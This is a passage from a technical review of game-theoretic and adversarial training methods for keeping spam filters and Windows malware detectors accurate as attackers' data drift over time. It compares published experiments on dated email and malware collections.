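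### When both sides choose at once

Because a spammer's aims are not the exact opposite of the filter's, the prediction game that Brückner and colleagues proposed in 2012 gives each side its own cost:

learner's cost = the sum over messages of cᵢ × loss(score of altered message i, true label) + (ρ_L / 2) × the sum of squared weights

senders' cost = the sum over messages of kᵢ × loss(score of altered message i, "legitimate") + (ρ_S / 2n) × the sum over messages of the squared distance moved.

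The factors cᵢ and kᵢ give the importance of each message to each side, and ρ_L and ρ_S set the penalties for large weights and large alterations. The senders' loss is low when the filter treats a message as legitimate, whether or not it is. The model combines all senders, honest and dishonest, into one player. This player and the filter have opposing interests on spam but the same interest on legitimate mail, which could not happen in a zero-sum game.

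Both sides choose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a filter and a set of alterations from which neither side can lower its own loss by changing alone. Brückner and colleagues argue that it is rational for senders to play an equilibrium only if each side knows the other's loss function and options, each tries to minimize its own loss, and there is exactly one equilibrium. If there were two, the learner might prepare for one while the senders played the other, and the loss could be arbitrarily high for both.

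They prove that there is a single equilibrium under several conditions. Both losses must be smooth and convex (curving upwards, so that they have no false minimum) and must have the same curvature, and the penalties must be strong enough. With the logistic loss and equal importance for all messages, it is sufficient that

ρ_L × ρ_S ≥ 1.

If the penalty for altering data is small, with ρ_S = 0.1, the proof applies only when the learner's penalty ρ_L is at least 10. With ρ_S = 2, ρ_L = 0.5 is enough. Brückner and colleagues see this as common sense, because a model should fit old data less closely when the new data may differ greatly from them. When the proof requires a strong penalty, that penalty could also account for part of any gain over a lightly penalised baseline. Kanzow, the third author, found a flaw in the other two authors' earlier proof, from 2009.

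The theory also requires that changes to a message can vary continuously, but a word is either in it or not. Brückner and colleagues say that allowing words to be partly present usually makes the filter more defensive than it needs to be, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

An equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee than the min-max limit, which covers every change within S, including accidental ones. The equilibrium filter is the best response to one particular set of changes, and if the senders choose others, the learner may do arbitrarily badly.

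### When the spammer sees the filter first

Spammers can send test messages and see which ones get through. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected that this violates the Nash game's assumption of simultaneous choice. In their game, the learner commits to a filter, and the senders then observe it and choose the alterations with the lowest cost to themselves. The learner picks

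w = the filter with the lowest learner's cost, given that the senders respond to it in their own best way.

If several responses are equally good for the senders, the learner assumes they will choose the one that is worst for the filter. Assuming that the senders know the filter fully is also pessimistic, since email providers don't publish their filters.

Problems with one optimisation inside another are called bilevel, and even the simplest are hard to solve. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable by assuming that the senders' loss is convex, that the penalty for altering a message grows with the square of the distance it moves, and that a message can move anywhere in the feature space. Each message then has exactly one best destination, reached by moving in a straight line along the filter's weight vector, so a single number per message describes how far it moves and the two nested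 problems become one.

The two-feature filter with weights (1, 2) shows how anticipating senders' changes can help. Suppose that every sender minimizes the message's score plus 2.5 times the squared distance moved. Each sender then lowers the first feature by 0.2 and the second by 0.4, which lowers every score by 1. If the filter continues to mark only messages with scores above zero as spam, it misses 3.7 per cent of spam instead of 1.3 per cent. A designer who foresees the change can lower the threshold to −1, which returns both error rates to 1.3 per cent.

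But if the senders never respond, the lower threshold wrongly marks 3.7 per cent of legitimate mail as spam, nearly three times as much as before. A filter designed for a particular response can lose accuracy from the first day if people respond less than expected.

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumptions of convexity and a single best response. Its opponent generates new messages instead of altering old ones, choosing how often each word appears. Several choices can be equally good for this opponent, so the pessimistic rule for ties matters again.

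The drawback is that their algorithm may not find the best filter, because it looks for points that satisfy conditions every optimum must meet, and other points can meet them too. The result also depended heavily on where the search began. Starting with word frequencies from real messages worked most consistently, which suggests that an opponent with no limits is a poor model of a spammer.

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits how much the opponent can change a message. It uses BERT to represent each message as a list of numbers and requires the altered message to stay close to the original in cosine similarity, which is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction. In the paper's example, a spammer changes "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it" to "Your account is in danger! Click here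 to fix it". The new version has a similarity of 0.992 to the original and evades a small demonstration filter. A string of random letters evades the filter even more successfully, so an unrestricted opponent would prefer it, even though it would be useless as spam. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules out the random string, which scores only 0.735.

With the losses used in the paper, the alteration that best evades the filter also raises the learner's loss most, and each message has its own limit on alteration. An exact solution to the game would therefore be a min-max solution, as in adversarial training, for the messages that the opponent controls, with a perturbation set defined by cosine similarity. But the opponent controls at most ten of the 2,000 training messages in the experiments, so the worst-case training loss gives no useful bound on the later loss if most later mail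 changes. Some lists of numbers within the alteration limit may also not correspond to any message that someone could write.

### What the designer has to know

Each method replaces the assumption that the data stay the same with an assumption about how they change. Adversarial training requires a perturbation set, the feature-deletion game requires K, and the Nash and Stackelberg games require the senders' costs. Benfield and colleagues suggest setting the similarity limit from pairs of original and altered messages, but acknowledge that a provider is unlikely to have earlier versions of a spam email. Without such pairs, the designer can try several limits and keep the one that works best on held-out training data.

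Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that the games' assumptions about knowledge suit security, because attackers try to conceal what the defender is supposed to know. They propose a Bayesian approach that treats the attacker's aims and abilities as uncertain. This avoids relying on a single guess, but the designer still has to supply the probabilities.

The single-response games also don't model time. The senders respond once, as in the model of Perdomo and colleagues, so a game may correctly predict the level a filter's performance finally reaches without predicting how quickly it gets there. For a provider who keeps retraining, Brückner and colleagues suggest a series of repeated games.

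## Spam filters trained once and tested on later mail

A prediction game protects a filter only if the game's assumptions about senders roughly hold. Researchers can test those assumptions on dated collections of email. They train an ordinary filter and a game-trained one on the oldest messages, leave both unchanged, and score them on later mail, which contains spam from real spammers rather than the game's hypothetical senders.

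Brückner and colleagues ran this test on four collections.

| Collection | Source | Emails | Dates | Average length of a test block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | an email service provider | 169,612 | June 2007 – April 2010 | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Mailing lists | public mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap (an address that exists only to attract spam) | 128,117 | April 1999 – May 2006 | 4 months |
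| Private | the researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | August 2005 – March 2010 | 3 months |
| TREC 2007 | a public test collection for spam filters | 75,496 | April – July 2007 | 4 to 5 days |

They sorted each collection by date and reserved the 2,000 oldest emails for training and the next 2,000 for tuning. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages at random from the training emails and repeated the draw 20 times, so each method produced 20 filters. They divided the rest of the mail into 20 successive blocks and averaged the 20 filters' F-measures on each block. The filters received no further training.

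Three of the six methods don't account for senders changing their messages to evade the filter: logistic regression, the support vector machine (SVM, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights), and a variant of the SVM with a smoothed loss. The other three do. The deletion-game SVM follows Globerson and Roweis and assumes that senders will remove up to 25 words from each spam message. Nash logistic regression and the Nash SVM use the equilibrium of the Nash game, in which senders can add and remove words but incur a penalty for doing so.

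### Wins on later mail

In every block, Brückner and colleagues compared each pair of methods with a paired t-test across the 20 training samples and counted a win when the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. With 20 blocks in each of four collections, each pair was compared 80 times.

| Method | Wins and losses against the ordinary SVM | Wins and losses against ordinary logistic regression |
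|---|---|---|
| Nash SVM | 65 to 2 | 71 to 2 |
| Nash logistic regression | 57 to 8 | 59 to 5 |
| Deletion-game SVM | 20 to 30 | 29 to 19 |
| SVM with smoothed loss | 0 to 53 | 5 to 49 |

The SVM with smoothed loss is a useful control because it has the same loss and the same kind of penalty as the Nash SVM but no opponent. It was the weakest of the six methods, and the Nash SVM beat it 74 to 2, so the change of loss function cannot explain the Nash SVM's success.

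Training against a simulated opponent did not always help, though. The deletion game is the closest of the three games to adversarial training, because its opponent's only goal is to harm the filter, but filters trained with it did worse than the ordinary SVM more often than they did better. The reason may be that the opponent only deletes words. Real spammers also add innocent words, as Fawcett described, and the deletion game does not prepare a filter for that. On the provider's training mail, its opponent removed an average of 24.8 words from each spam message, almost its full allowance, and added none. The opponent in Nash logistic regression removed 31.2 words and added 22.5, and it made fewer than two changes to the average legitimate email.

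The t-tests show that the results depend little on which 400 of the oldest emails the researchers drew, but they don't measure how much the results depend on the start date. All the filters for a collection were trained on emails from the same 2,000 and tested on the same later mail, so the 80 comparisons cover only four periods.

The TREC 2007 collection covers about three months of mail. All the methods did about equally well on it, with a slight advantage for the Nash SVM, and Brückner and colleagues believe that its training and test mail came from nearly identical distributions. The small advantage is consistent with the idea that the Nash filters help mainly against drift. But a single short collection is weak evidence, and it may have differed from the other collections in ways besides its length.

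### The price of protection

In another experiment, Brückner and colleagues tested the filters with and without a simulated attack. The filters again learned from 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails. A simulated sender took 400 other emails from the same early period and either left them unchanged or altered them according to the Nash equilibrium. The sender computed separate alterations for logistic regression and the SVM. The table gives average F-measures over 100 repetitions.

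| Collection | Mail | Logistic regression | Nash logistic regression | SVM | Nash SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | unaltered | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.939 |
| Provider | altered | 0.912 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists | unaltered | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Mailing lists | altered | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| Private | unaltered | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
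| Private | altered | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | unaltered | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| TREC 2007 | altered | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

On the provider's mail, the attack lowered the F-measure of ordinary logistic regression from 0.957 to 0.912 but barely changed that of the Nash version, which scored 0.924 without the attack and 0.925 with it. The Nash version therefore scored 3.3 points lower than ordinary logistic regression without the attack and 1.3 points higher with it. If attacks came and went, it would have the higher average only if they were under way more than about 72 per cent of the time. On the mailing lists, it scored 0.3 points lower without the attack and 1.8 points higher with it, so it would have the higher average if attacks were under way more than about 14 per cent of the time.

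These savings are close to a best case, because the simulated sender makes exactly the changes that the Nash filters are designed to handle. The experiment also doesn't test the filters on later mail, but it does give each filter's score on mail from its own training period, which is the baseline for measuring decay.

### Slower decay or a higher level

The win counts measure how often one filter scored higher than another, not how quickly their scores fell. Brückner and colleagues plot the F-measures block by block but give no numbers for the slopes or individual blocks, so readers have to judge by eye whether the lead widens over time.

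The two experiments together provide some indirect evidence that the ordinary filters lost more accuracy over time than the Nash filters. On the provider's unaltered mail from the training period, Nash logistic regression was 3.3 points behind the ordinary version, and the Nash SVM was 1.6 points behind the ordinary SVM. On the provider's later mail, both Nash filters were clearly ahead.

The Nash SVM probably overtook the ordinary SVM early. At most 20 of its 65 wins came from the 20 blocks of TREC 2007, so it won at least 45 of the 60 blocks in the three long collections. It would have won fewer of those if its lead had taken years to build up. The Nash filters therefore seem to have lost less performance in the first months and then stayed ahead. Their lead may have kept growing after that, but the win counts are not enough to establish it.

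Label shift could explain part of the reversal. The simulated test used equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, whereas the later blocks apparently kept whatever mix had arrived. A filter trained on disguised spam may well mark more mail as spam. Suppose a cautious filter catches 90 per cent of spam and wrongly marks 2 per cent of legitimate mail, while a strict filter catches 95 per cent and wrongly marks 8 per cent. When half the mail is spam, both have an F-measure of 0.94. When 80 per cent is spam, the cautious filter still scores 0.94 but the strict one scores 0.96. Brückner and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, so readers cannot check whether the Nash filters gained in this way.

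Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, later summarised the result as a fall in F-measure over time of up to 17 per cent for the standard filters and up to 7 per cent for the game-trained filters. Brückner and colleagues do not state either figure, so both were presumably read from the graphs. The 17 per cent figure is plausible, since the graph for the provider's mail covers F-measures from 0.76 to 0.94, and a fall of 17 points would span almost that whole range.

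But "up to" gives only the worst fall in each group, and the two may come from different collections or years. The size of a fall also depends on the starting level. Suppose both figures are percentage points for logistic regression on the provider's mail, measured from the scores for unaltered mail. The ordinary filter would then have dropped to about 0.79 and the Nash filter to about 0.85. That lead of nearly 7 points would still be valuable, but it is smaller than the 10 points that the two falls suggest because the Nash filter started lower.

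### Why small samples favoured the Nash filters

Brückner and colleagues varied the number of training emails from the provider's collection between 50 and 3,200. The Nash filters' lead was largest with small training sets and shrank as the sets grew. A commercial provider can collect far more than 3,200 labelled emails, so the lead might disappear in practice.

Overfitting is an obvious explanation. The provider's collection contains 541,713 distinct terms, and a sample of 400 emails gives very little evidence about most of them, so an ordinary filter can learn coincidental links between words and spam. Training against a simulated sender who removes those words makes the filter rely on them less, much as a penalty on large weights does.

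Overfitting does not seem to be the whole explanation, though, because the Nash filters did slightly worse in seven of the eight comparisons on unaltered mail from the training period. They had just as few emails to learn from in that test, so they should have done better there too if overfitting were the only cause.

It seems more likely that small samples become a problem when the mail drifts. Two hundred spam messages from a short period may contain only a few versions of each campaign. The filter can then recognise more mail from the same weeks by a handful of telltale words, but it fails once spammers replace those words. A larger sample contains more versions, so the filter learns more ways to recognise a campaign. The simulated sender supplies artificial versions instead. If so, extra mail and a simulated sender are partial substitutes, which would explain why the gap shrinks. Brückner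 and colleagues did not test this explanation, and testing it would require a study of which words each filter relies on.

Training a Nash filter also took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary filter. The extra time matters little to someone who trains a filter once, but a provider with plenty of labelled mail may be able to improve accuracy in less time by training an ordinary filter on more of it.

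### The problem of setting the opponent's cost

If the designer of a Nash game penalizes altering messages very heavily, the imagined senders change almost nothing and the filter ends up close to an ordinary one. If the penalty is low, the filter is trained against heavy disguise and may discard useful evidence.

Brückner and colleagues tried to choose the senders' cost and the learner's penalty on large weights by training on emails from the oldest 2,000 and comparing results on emails from the next 2,000. This worked for the penalty, because in all four collections the value that did best on the newer emails was close to the best value for the later test mail. It did not work for the senders' cost, which had almost no effect on the F-measure on the tuning emails, although the game's settings mattered much more on later mail. They concluded that the cost is difficult to estimate without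 labelled mail from the test period or other knowledge about the senders.

The tuning emails were probably too close in time to the training emails. The provider's collection averages about 160 emails a day, so 2,000 emails would arrive in less than two weeks. Spammers had little time to change their messages between training and tuning, whereas the test covered nearly three years. A provider with a year of labelled mail could leave several months between the training and tuning emails, and the senders' cost might then make a visible difference. The provider would still have to assume that spammers will change as much in the coming year as in the last one.

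The researchers set the cost parameter to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM in all four collections. These values had generally done best on the tuning emails across a wide range of learner's penalties, but the cost made so little difference there that this is a weak reason to prefer them. The same experiment also identified the settings that did best on the test mail. The researchers say they did not use those settings later, so the comparison is not openly circular. Still, another designer with the same tuning results could reasonably have chosen a different cost and obtained a smaller lead.

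The ordinary filters' penalties were also chosen using the tuning emails, so they suited mail that was only slightly newer than the training mail. A heavier penalty might have made these filters worse at first and better later, the same trade that the Nash filters make. The study didn't test an ordinary filter with a heavier penalty, so a heavier penalty alone, without the game model, may have been enough to produce part of the Nash filters' lead.

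The settings also affect whether the game has a single solution. The proof that it does applies only when the learner's penalty times the senders' penalty is at least 1. In trials on the provider's mail, repeated runs still reached the same filter when the product was as low as 1/4, but at 1/8 or 1/16, some runs did not converge and others reached different filters.

*Prediction Games*, Brückner's doctoral dissertation (2012), also tested filters from the Stackelberg game, in which senders see the filter before they act. He reports that both the Stackelberg and Nash filters beat the existing methods in most of his spam comparisons. The dissertation's Nash experiments repeat the earlier ones on the same four collections and give the same win counts, so they are not a second test of those filters.

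In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda used historical spam to study how filters' learned weights and accuracy change, but tested an adversarially trained classifier on synthetic data instead of later mail. Such a test can show that the classifier resists a simulated spammer, but not that real spammers went on to behave like the simulated one.

### A filter that hardly decayed in four years

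In a second experiment on dated mail, the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter reportedly fell from 97 to 75 per cent over four years, while a linear filter trained using a game-theoretic method stayed above 95 per cent. Bošanský and colleagues attribute the experiment to Colbaugh and Glass (2012), *Predictive defense against evolving adversaries*.

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, describe what appears to be the same experiment. They trained both filters once, on the 1,000 oldest spam messages and the 1,000 oldest legitimate emails in a collection of about 128,000. They then tested the filters on mail from each of the next 16 quarters, with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages in each. The naive Bayes filter became much less accurate, while the game-trained filter's accuracy hardly changed.

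Because the quarters were balanced, changes in the share of spam cannot explain the difference. Guessing would be right half the time, so the naive Bayes filter lost almost half of its advantage over guessing when its accuracy fell from 97 to 75 per cent.

But the game is not the only difference between the two filters. Naive Bayes sets the weight of each feature separately, whereas the linear filter fits all its weights together. The linear filter also used only 20 features, each a weighted combination of words from a vocabulary of more than 250,000. Such a combination may change very little when one word goes out of use. This compression would not have noticeably changed accuracy at the start, since naive Bayes reached about 97 per cent in cross-validation with anything from 5 to 100,000 features, but it could still have affected how fast accuracy fell. An ordinary linear filter on the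 same 20 features would have isolated the effect of the game, but the study does not include one.

Brückner and colleagues' results are a rough substitute. Their mailing-list collection has almost the same number of emails, covers the same years, and its spam comes from the same trap, so the two studies probably used much the same mail. Their graph for this collection shows all six methods on a scale that starts at an F-measure of 0.87, so the ordinary SVM and logistic regression seem to have stayed above that level for about seven years, although they were trained on only 400 emails.

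On balanced mail, an F-measure of 0.87 implies an accuracy of at least 85 per cent. If an ordinary linear filter were that accurate in the other test, it would close at least half of the final gap between naive Bayes, at 75 per cent, and the game-trained filter, at 95 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different features and probably different proportions of spam, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the weakness of naive Bayes. The studies also probably share some mail, so they are not two independent confirmations that game-based training helps.

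The game itself may have done little more than penalise large weights. In the formula that Colbaugh and colleagues give, the opponent adds the same alteration to every message, legitimate mail included. For a linear filter,

score of altered message = score of original message + score of the alteration.

The last term is the same for every message, so the opponent can only shift all the scores by the same amount, and the size of the filter's weights determines how far. With the experiment's squared loss, the damage depends on this shift and on whether the filter's scores are already too high or too low on average. Training against such an opponent is close to ordinary least squares with an extra penalty on large weights and on any overall bias in the scores. If the software followed the printed formula, a standard linear filter with a suitable penalty might have lasted as long as the adversarially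 trained one.

Colbaugh and colleagues also examined whether spam changes in a predictable direction, and found that the average value of one leading feature in spam moved almost steadily towards its value in legitimate mail between January 2001 and July 2003. The value in legitimate mail hardly changed. In *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense* (2013), Colbaugh, Glass and Zage checked the five most significant features in each of six collections of spam, phishing and malware. In 28 of the 30 cases, the malicious examples had become more like the harmless ones.

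They interpret this as rational adaptation by attackers, but it could also have a simpler cause. If a feature counts as significant because it separated the classes unusually well in the early data, it will tend to separate them less well later, even if the attackers don't adapt. The end of a spam campaign would have the same effect, because the words peculiar to it would become as rare in spam as in legitimate mail. Training against an opponent who makes spam resemble legitimate mail could prepare a filter for any drift in that direction, even if nobody intended the drift as evasion.

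Changes in real spam also seem to have hurt accuracy far less than a worst-case attack would. Colbaugh and colleagues found that a linear filter with 20 features correctly classified 98.4 per cent of the 2,000 training emails, but its accuracy fell to 66.1 per cent when they computed an attack against it. The game-trained filter reportedly stayed at or above 95 per cent on four years of real mail. A filter can stay accurate on real mail for years and still be easy to defeat for someone who knows its weights.

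## Malware detectors retrained every week or month

The spam filters in these experiments were never retrained on newer mail, but antivirus companies do retrain their detectors. Retraining removes some of the decay, so there is less left for robust training to prevent. Bošanský and colleagues therefore tested whether the gains reported for spam carry over to Windows malware when the standard model is also retrained on fresh data before every test. They published the study in 2024 but did most of the work in 2022.

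There are reasons to think that malware changes in partly predictable ways. A malware family that spreads quickly in one month will probably still be spreading in the next, and malware authors copy each other's successful techniques. They also make small, easy changes to avoid matching the patterns that antivirus products look for. Adversarial training imitates only these small changes.

### The test

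The first dataset, EMBER2018, is public and describes one million Windows programs, each dated to the month. The second consists of 3,679,159 programs that the antivirus company Avast recorded between July and December 2019, about 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless ones a day. Bošanský and colleagues built it because malware can change a lot within a month and because some months in EMBER2018 have many more files than others. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) also notes that the share of malware in EMBER varies from month to month. In both datasets, 2,381 numbers describe each program's bytes, text strings, file header and imported functions.

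On EMBER2018, the researchers trained a neural network on three months of data and tested it on the following month, then moved both windows forward a month and started again, for nine rounds in all. On the Avast data, they trained on four weeks and tested on the fifth. They repeated every setting at least three times with different random seeds.

Every training batch contained equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. Adversarial training added an altered copy of each malicious file and included each harmless file twice to keep the batch balanced. Differences between the methods therefore can't be explained by differences in the proportion of malware.

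They altered the malware in two ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The amount was 0.1 or 1 standard deviation, depending on the dataset. The other method, which they call PGD, moves each feature in proportion to its gradient. After either step, they moved impossible values, such as a negative byte count, back into the permitted range.

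They set each detector's threshold on held-back files from the training months or weeks, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent. On the test files, the actual rates were usually slightly above the target and similar for all methods. There were exceptions, such as a week in December when the FGSM detector's rate was 22 per cent against a target of 10. Apart from these, the rates were close enough to compare detection fairly.

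Bošanský and colleagues split each period's files at random. They also trained a reference model on the older training data plus 70 per cent of the test period's files, and tested all the models on another 10 per cent. The reference model's lead over the retrained standard model probably overstates how much a method could gain by predicting the next period's malware, because a random split can put near-copies of test files in the reference model's training data.

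### How fast the detectors aged

Before comparing training methods, Bošanský and colleagues tested some standard models on later periods without retraining them. On the Avast data, models trained in July and early August caught only 60 to 75 per cent of malware in some October weeks, whereas models trained on September's files caught more than 95 per cent. The decline was uneven, and even old models caught more than 80 per cent in one week at the end of November. On EMBER2018, the oldest model often trailed the newest ones by as much as 15 points in the last four months.

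A company that stopped retraining for two or three months could therefore lose 20 points or more. Bošanský and colleagues concluded that a method for countering drift has to beat a regularly retrained model, so they compared methods only on the period right after training. They did not report how adversarially trained models performed after longer gaps, which would have directly tested whether such training slows the decay.

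### Adversarial training on the next period

Adversarial training made the detectors more robust to constructed examples. The FGSM models caught more altered malware than the standard model at every threshold, and the PGD models did so at the higher false-positive rates. PGD's effect was probably weak because its steps were small. Larger steps always made detection of later malware significantly worse. If the researchers chose small steps for that reason, they used future data to make the choice, which gave PGD a slight advantage.

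The methods differed little on the next period's real malware. FGSM was 1.2 points better than standard training at strict thresholds on EMBER2018 in March and April. It was about 0.6 points worse on average at looser thresholds. PGD was slightly worse than standard training on both datasets. The largest gap was about 3 points, on the Avast data in early September.

Adversarial training had little room for improvement on the Avast data, where the retrained standard model already caught more than 95 per cent of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Bošanský and colleagues explain that files from neighbouring weeks are strongly related and that a week leaves little time for drift. There was more room for improvement on EMBER2018, where the reference model's lead grew from about 5 points in the first months to more than 12 in October. But FGSM's best results came in the spring, when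 the lead was still small, so a lack of room can't fully explain why adversarial training helped so little.

### The families that changed most

Some malware is hard to detect because it resembles harmless software, not because it changes. Predicting future versions can't help with such malware, so Bošanský and colleagues ran a second experiment on 21 malware families from each dataset. They chose the families whose features differed most between training and test periods, including Emotet and Trickbot in the Avast data. To reduce computation, they used only the 100 most informative features.

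The standard model trained on batches of 256 harmless and 256 malicious files. For each of the other models, the researchers replaced 64 of the malicious files with altered malware, with generated predictions of future malware, or with real malware from the test period. The table gives the average difference in detection rate from the standard model, in percentage points, with thresholds set for a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

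| Replacement files | EMBER2018 | Avast data |
|---|---|---|
| Malware altered by FGSM | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Generated predictions | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 | +7.0 |

Retrained detectors could thus improve by only about 6 or 7 points, even on families selected for rapid change. Adversarial training gained at most a tenth of that. In its best week, in September on the Avast data, it was 3.5 points ahead of standard training. However, its gains disappeared at higher false-positive rates, and its F-measure was typically lower than the standard model's.

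Training on the generated predictions recovered about a fifth of the possible gain on EMBER2018 and almost half on the Avast data. It beat standard training in every test month on EMBER2018 and in all but two test weeks on the Avast data, when it trailed by 0.5 and 2 points. Its largest gain was 13 points, in the week starting 30 September. The result for the last Avast week is less reliable, because the model trained on generated malware had three times the standard model's false-positive rate.

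### Learning from past changes

Bošanský and colleagues produced the predictions with generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator alters the features of malware from one period to resemble those of malware from a later period. The discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's output from the real later malware, and its feedback is used to improve the generator.

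A generator could succeed by turning every input into the same convincing output. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second generator to reverse the change, and penalised the pair if a file passed through both did not end up close to the original. They also gave the networks each file's malware family so the generator could learn a different change for each family.

They trained a separate generator for each earlier point in the data, then applied all the generators to the malware in the current training window, using every family label in turn. A past change in one family could therefore produce a possible future version of another, much as malware authors copy each other.

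FGSM instead bases its changes on the current detector's weaknesses. Its poor results suggest that these families' own history predicted how they would change better than the detector's gradient did. However, the generators had also trained on older data that the standard model never saw, from before the current window, and some of their advantage may come from that data. A standard model trained on a longer history would have shown how much of it does, but the study does not include one.

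Bošanský and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Dai and colleagues (2021) for lacking a retrained baseline. The study found that adding generated malware to the training data raised accuracy by 10 per cent in more distant periods, but it compared this only with ordinary training. *Phantomware* (2026) also generates training data for future malware, with the aim of detecting emerging campaigns. It criticises adversarial training for mainly exposing a detector to specific evasion tactics.

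### Longer gaps between updates

A test on the next week's malware is a poor way to measure slow decay. Suppose a standard detector's detection rate falls by 2 percentage points a week and an adversarially trained one's falls by 1.5. If they start level, they differ by half a point after a week, which could easily be noise, but by 13 points after half a year. The spam filters went without an update for months or years, so the malware results don't contradict the spam results.

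Even a company that retrains weekly may not have reliable labels for last week's files. For *EMBER2024* (2025), Joyce, Zak and colleagues labelled 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. They made sure that antivirus products rescanned every apparently harmless file at least 30 days after it first appeared, and they collected the final verdicts after 90 days or more. A detector trained only on files that had waited 30 days for a verdict would always be at least a month behind the malware it faces. It would decay more than the weekly models of Bošanský and colleagues, so robust training would have more decay to prevent.

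In *EXE-Bench* (2026), Ponte, Gibert and colleagues left a much longer gap between training and testing. They trained 30 Windows detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them, without updates, on files dated 2019 to 2022. Many of the detectors used smoothing, a defence that classifies parts of a program or randomly altered copies of it and takes a majority vote. Smoothing has the same purpose as adversarial training but differs from it because it does not search for the worst alteration.

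MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, had an average F-measure of 0.52 on the later files, while its six smoothed versions scored between 0.45 and 0.56. For two other networks, BBDnn and NGramConv, every smoothed version scored lower than the original. The comparison is uneven because Ponte and colleagues set the ordinary networks' thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent but used a simple majority for the smoothed ones.

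### Changes that malware authors can make

Another weakness of the Avast study is that its adversarial examples are lists of feature values, not working programs. FGSM changes all 2,381 features at once, whereas a malware author who adds a block of data to a program changes its size, byte counts and several header values together, and may leave most other features alone. Moving impossible values back into range doesn't ensure that any real program has the resulting combination.

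Bošanský and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier research in which training on altered features also protected detectors against real changes to files. But in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found little or no such protection for malware. The feature changes pointed in different directions from the realistic ones and were much smaller. Training on unrealistic examples did protect their detector of network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). Realistic examples also took much longer to produce, at about 45 seconds for an altered malware file compared with 0.002 seconds for an altered list of features.

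*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* comes closest to repeating the Avast experiment on newer malware, and it includes realistic changes. Li, Akil and Bertino started with a detector that Li, Iyengar and colleagues presented in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*. The detector learns features that old and new malware share. Each month from July to November 2024, Li, Akil and Bertino updated it with 500 newly labelled files and tested it on the following month's malware. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the malware families in each test month had not appeared in the month before.

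The table gives the share of unaltered malware that each version caught, averaged over five test months and false-positive rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. Where an entry is a range, it covers three variants of the same method.

| Training | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 70.3% |
| Small changes to features | 66.6–69.0% |
| Large changes to features | 57.5–60.1% |
| Working files altered, new malware only | 70.0% |
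| Working files altered, old and new malware | 31.3% |

No version of adversarial training improved detection of the next month's malware, even when the altered files were working programs. Unrealistic alterations are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the weak results on the Avast data. In the last row, the altered files replaced the original malware instead of adding to it. This left the detector with few ordinary examples, which may explain the very low figure.

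The experiment is not a full replication. It lacks an ordinary retrained detector, since even the version without adversarial training used a special method to adapt to drift. The harmless files have no dates, so the experiment split only the malware by time. The baseline's detection rate had a standard deviation of almost 5 points across the five months, so the small differences from the baseline may be due to chance.

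### The missing test on EMBER2024

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison on EMBER2024, although the dataset suits it well. EMBER2024 contains the same number of files for each of 64 weeks, which fixes one of EMBER2018's main faults. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) uses EMBER2024 to measure drift within the six largest malware families, but with decision trees.

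Joyce and colleagues trained a standard detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12 without retraining. It caught 94.5 per cent of malware at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and they concluded that their features resist drift over short periods. They gave no score for held-back files from the training year, so it is unclear how much the detector's performance fell. Still, the high detection rate over three months suggests that robust training might do little to improve detection on most of these files too.

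Detectors have more room to improve on malware that evades detection. EMBER2024 has a separate "challenge" set of malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. The detector scored a random challenge file as less suspicious than a random harmless one 4.6 per cent of the time, about 15 times as often as with ordinary test malware. Adversarial training might help most with such files, because malware writers probably altered at least some of them to avoid detection.

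*Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) reports that only 605 of the 4,868 Windows programs in the challenge set first appeared after the training period, so few of them can serve as future data. VirusTotal's dates also don't always show when a Windows program first appeared, a problem they share with the dates for Android apps. In earlier research that Raff and Kapoor cite, antivirus companies sometimes saw a file 100 days before VirusTotal did. Some of the "new" malware in a weekly test may therefore be months old, which would make a detector's performance appear to decay more slowly than it does.

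## Malware detectors left unchanged for three years

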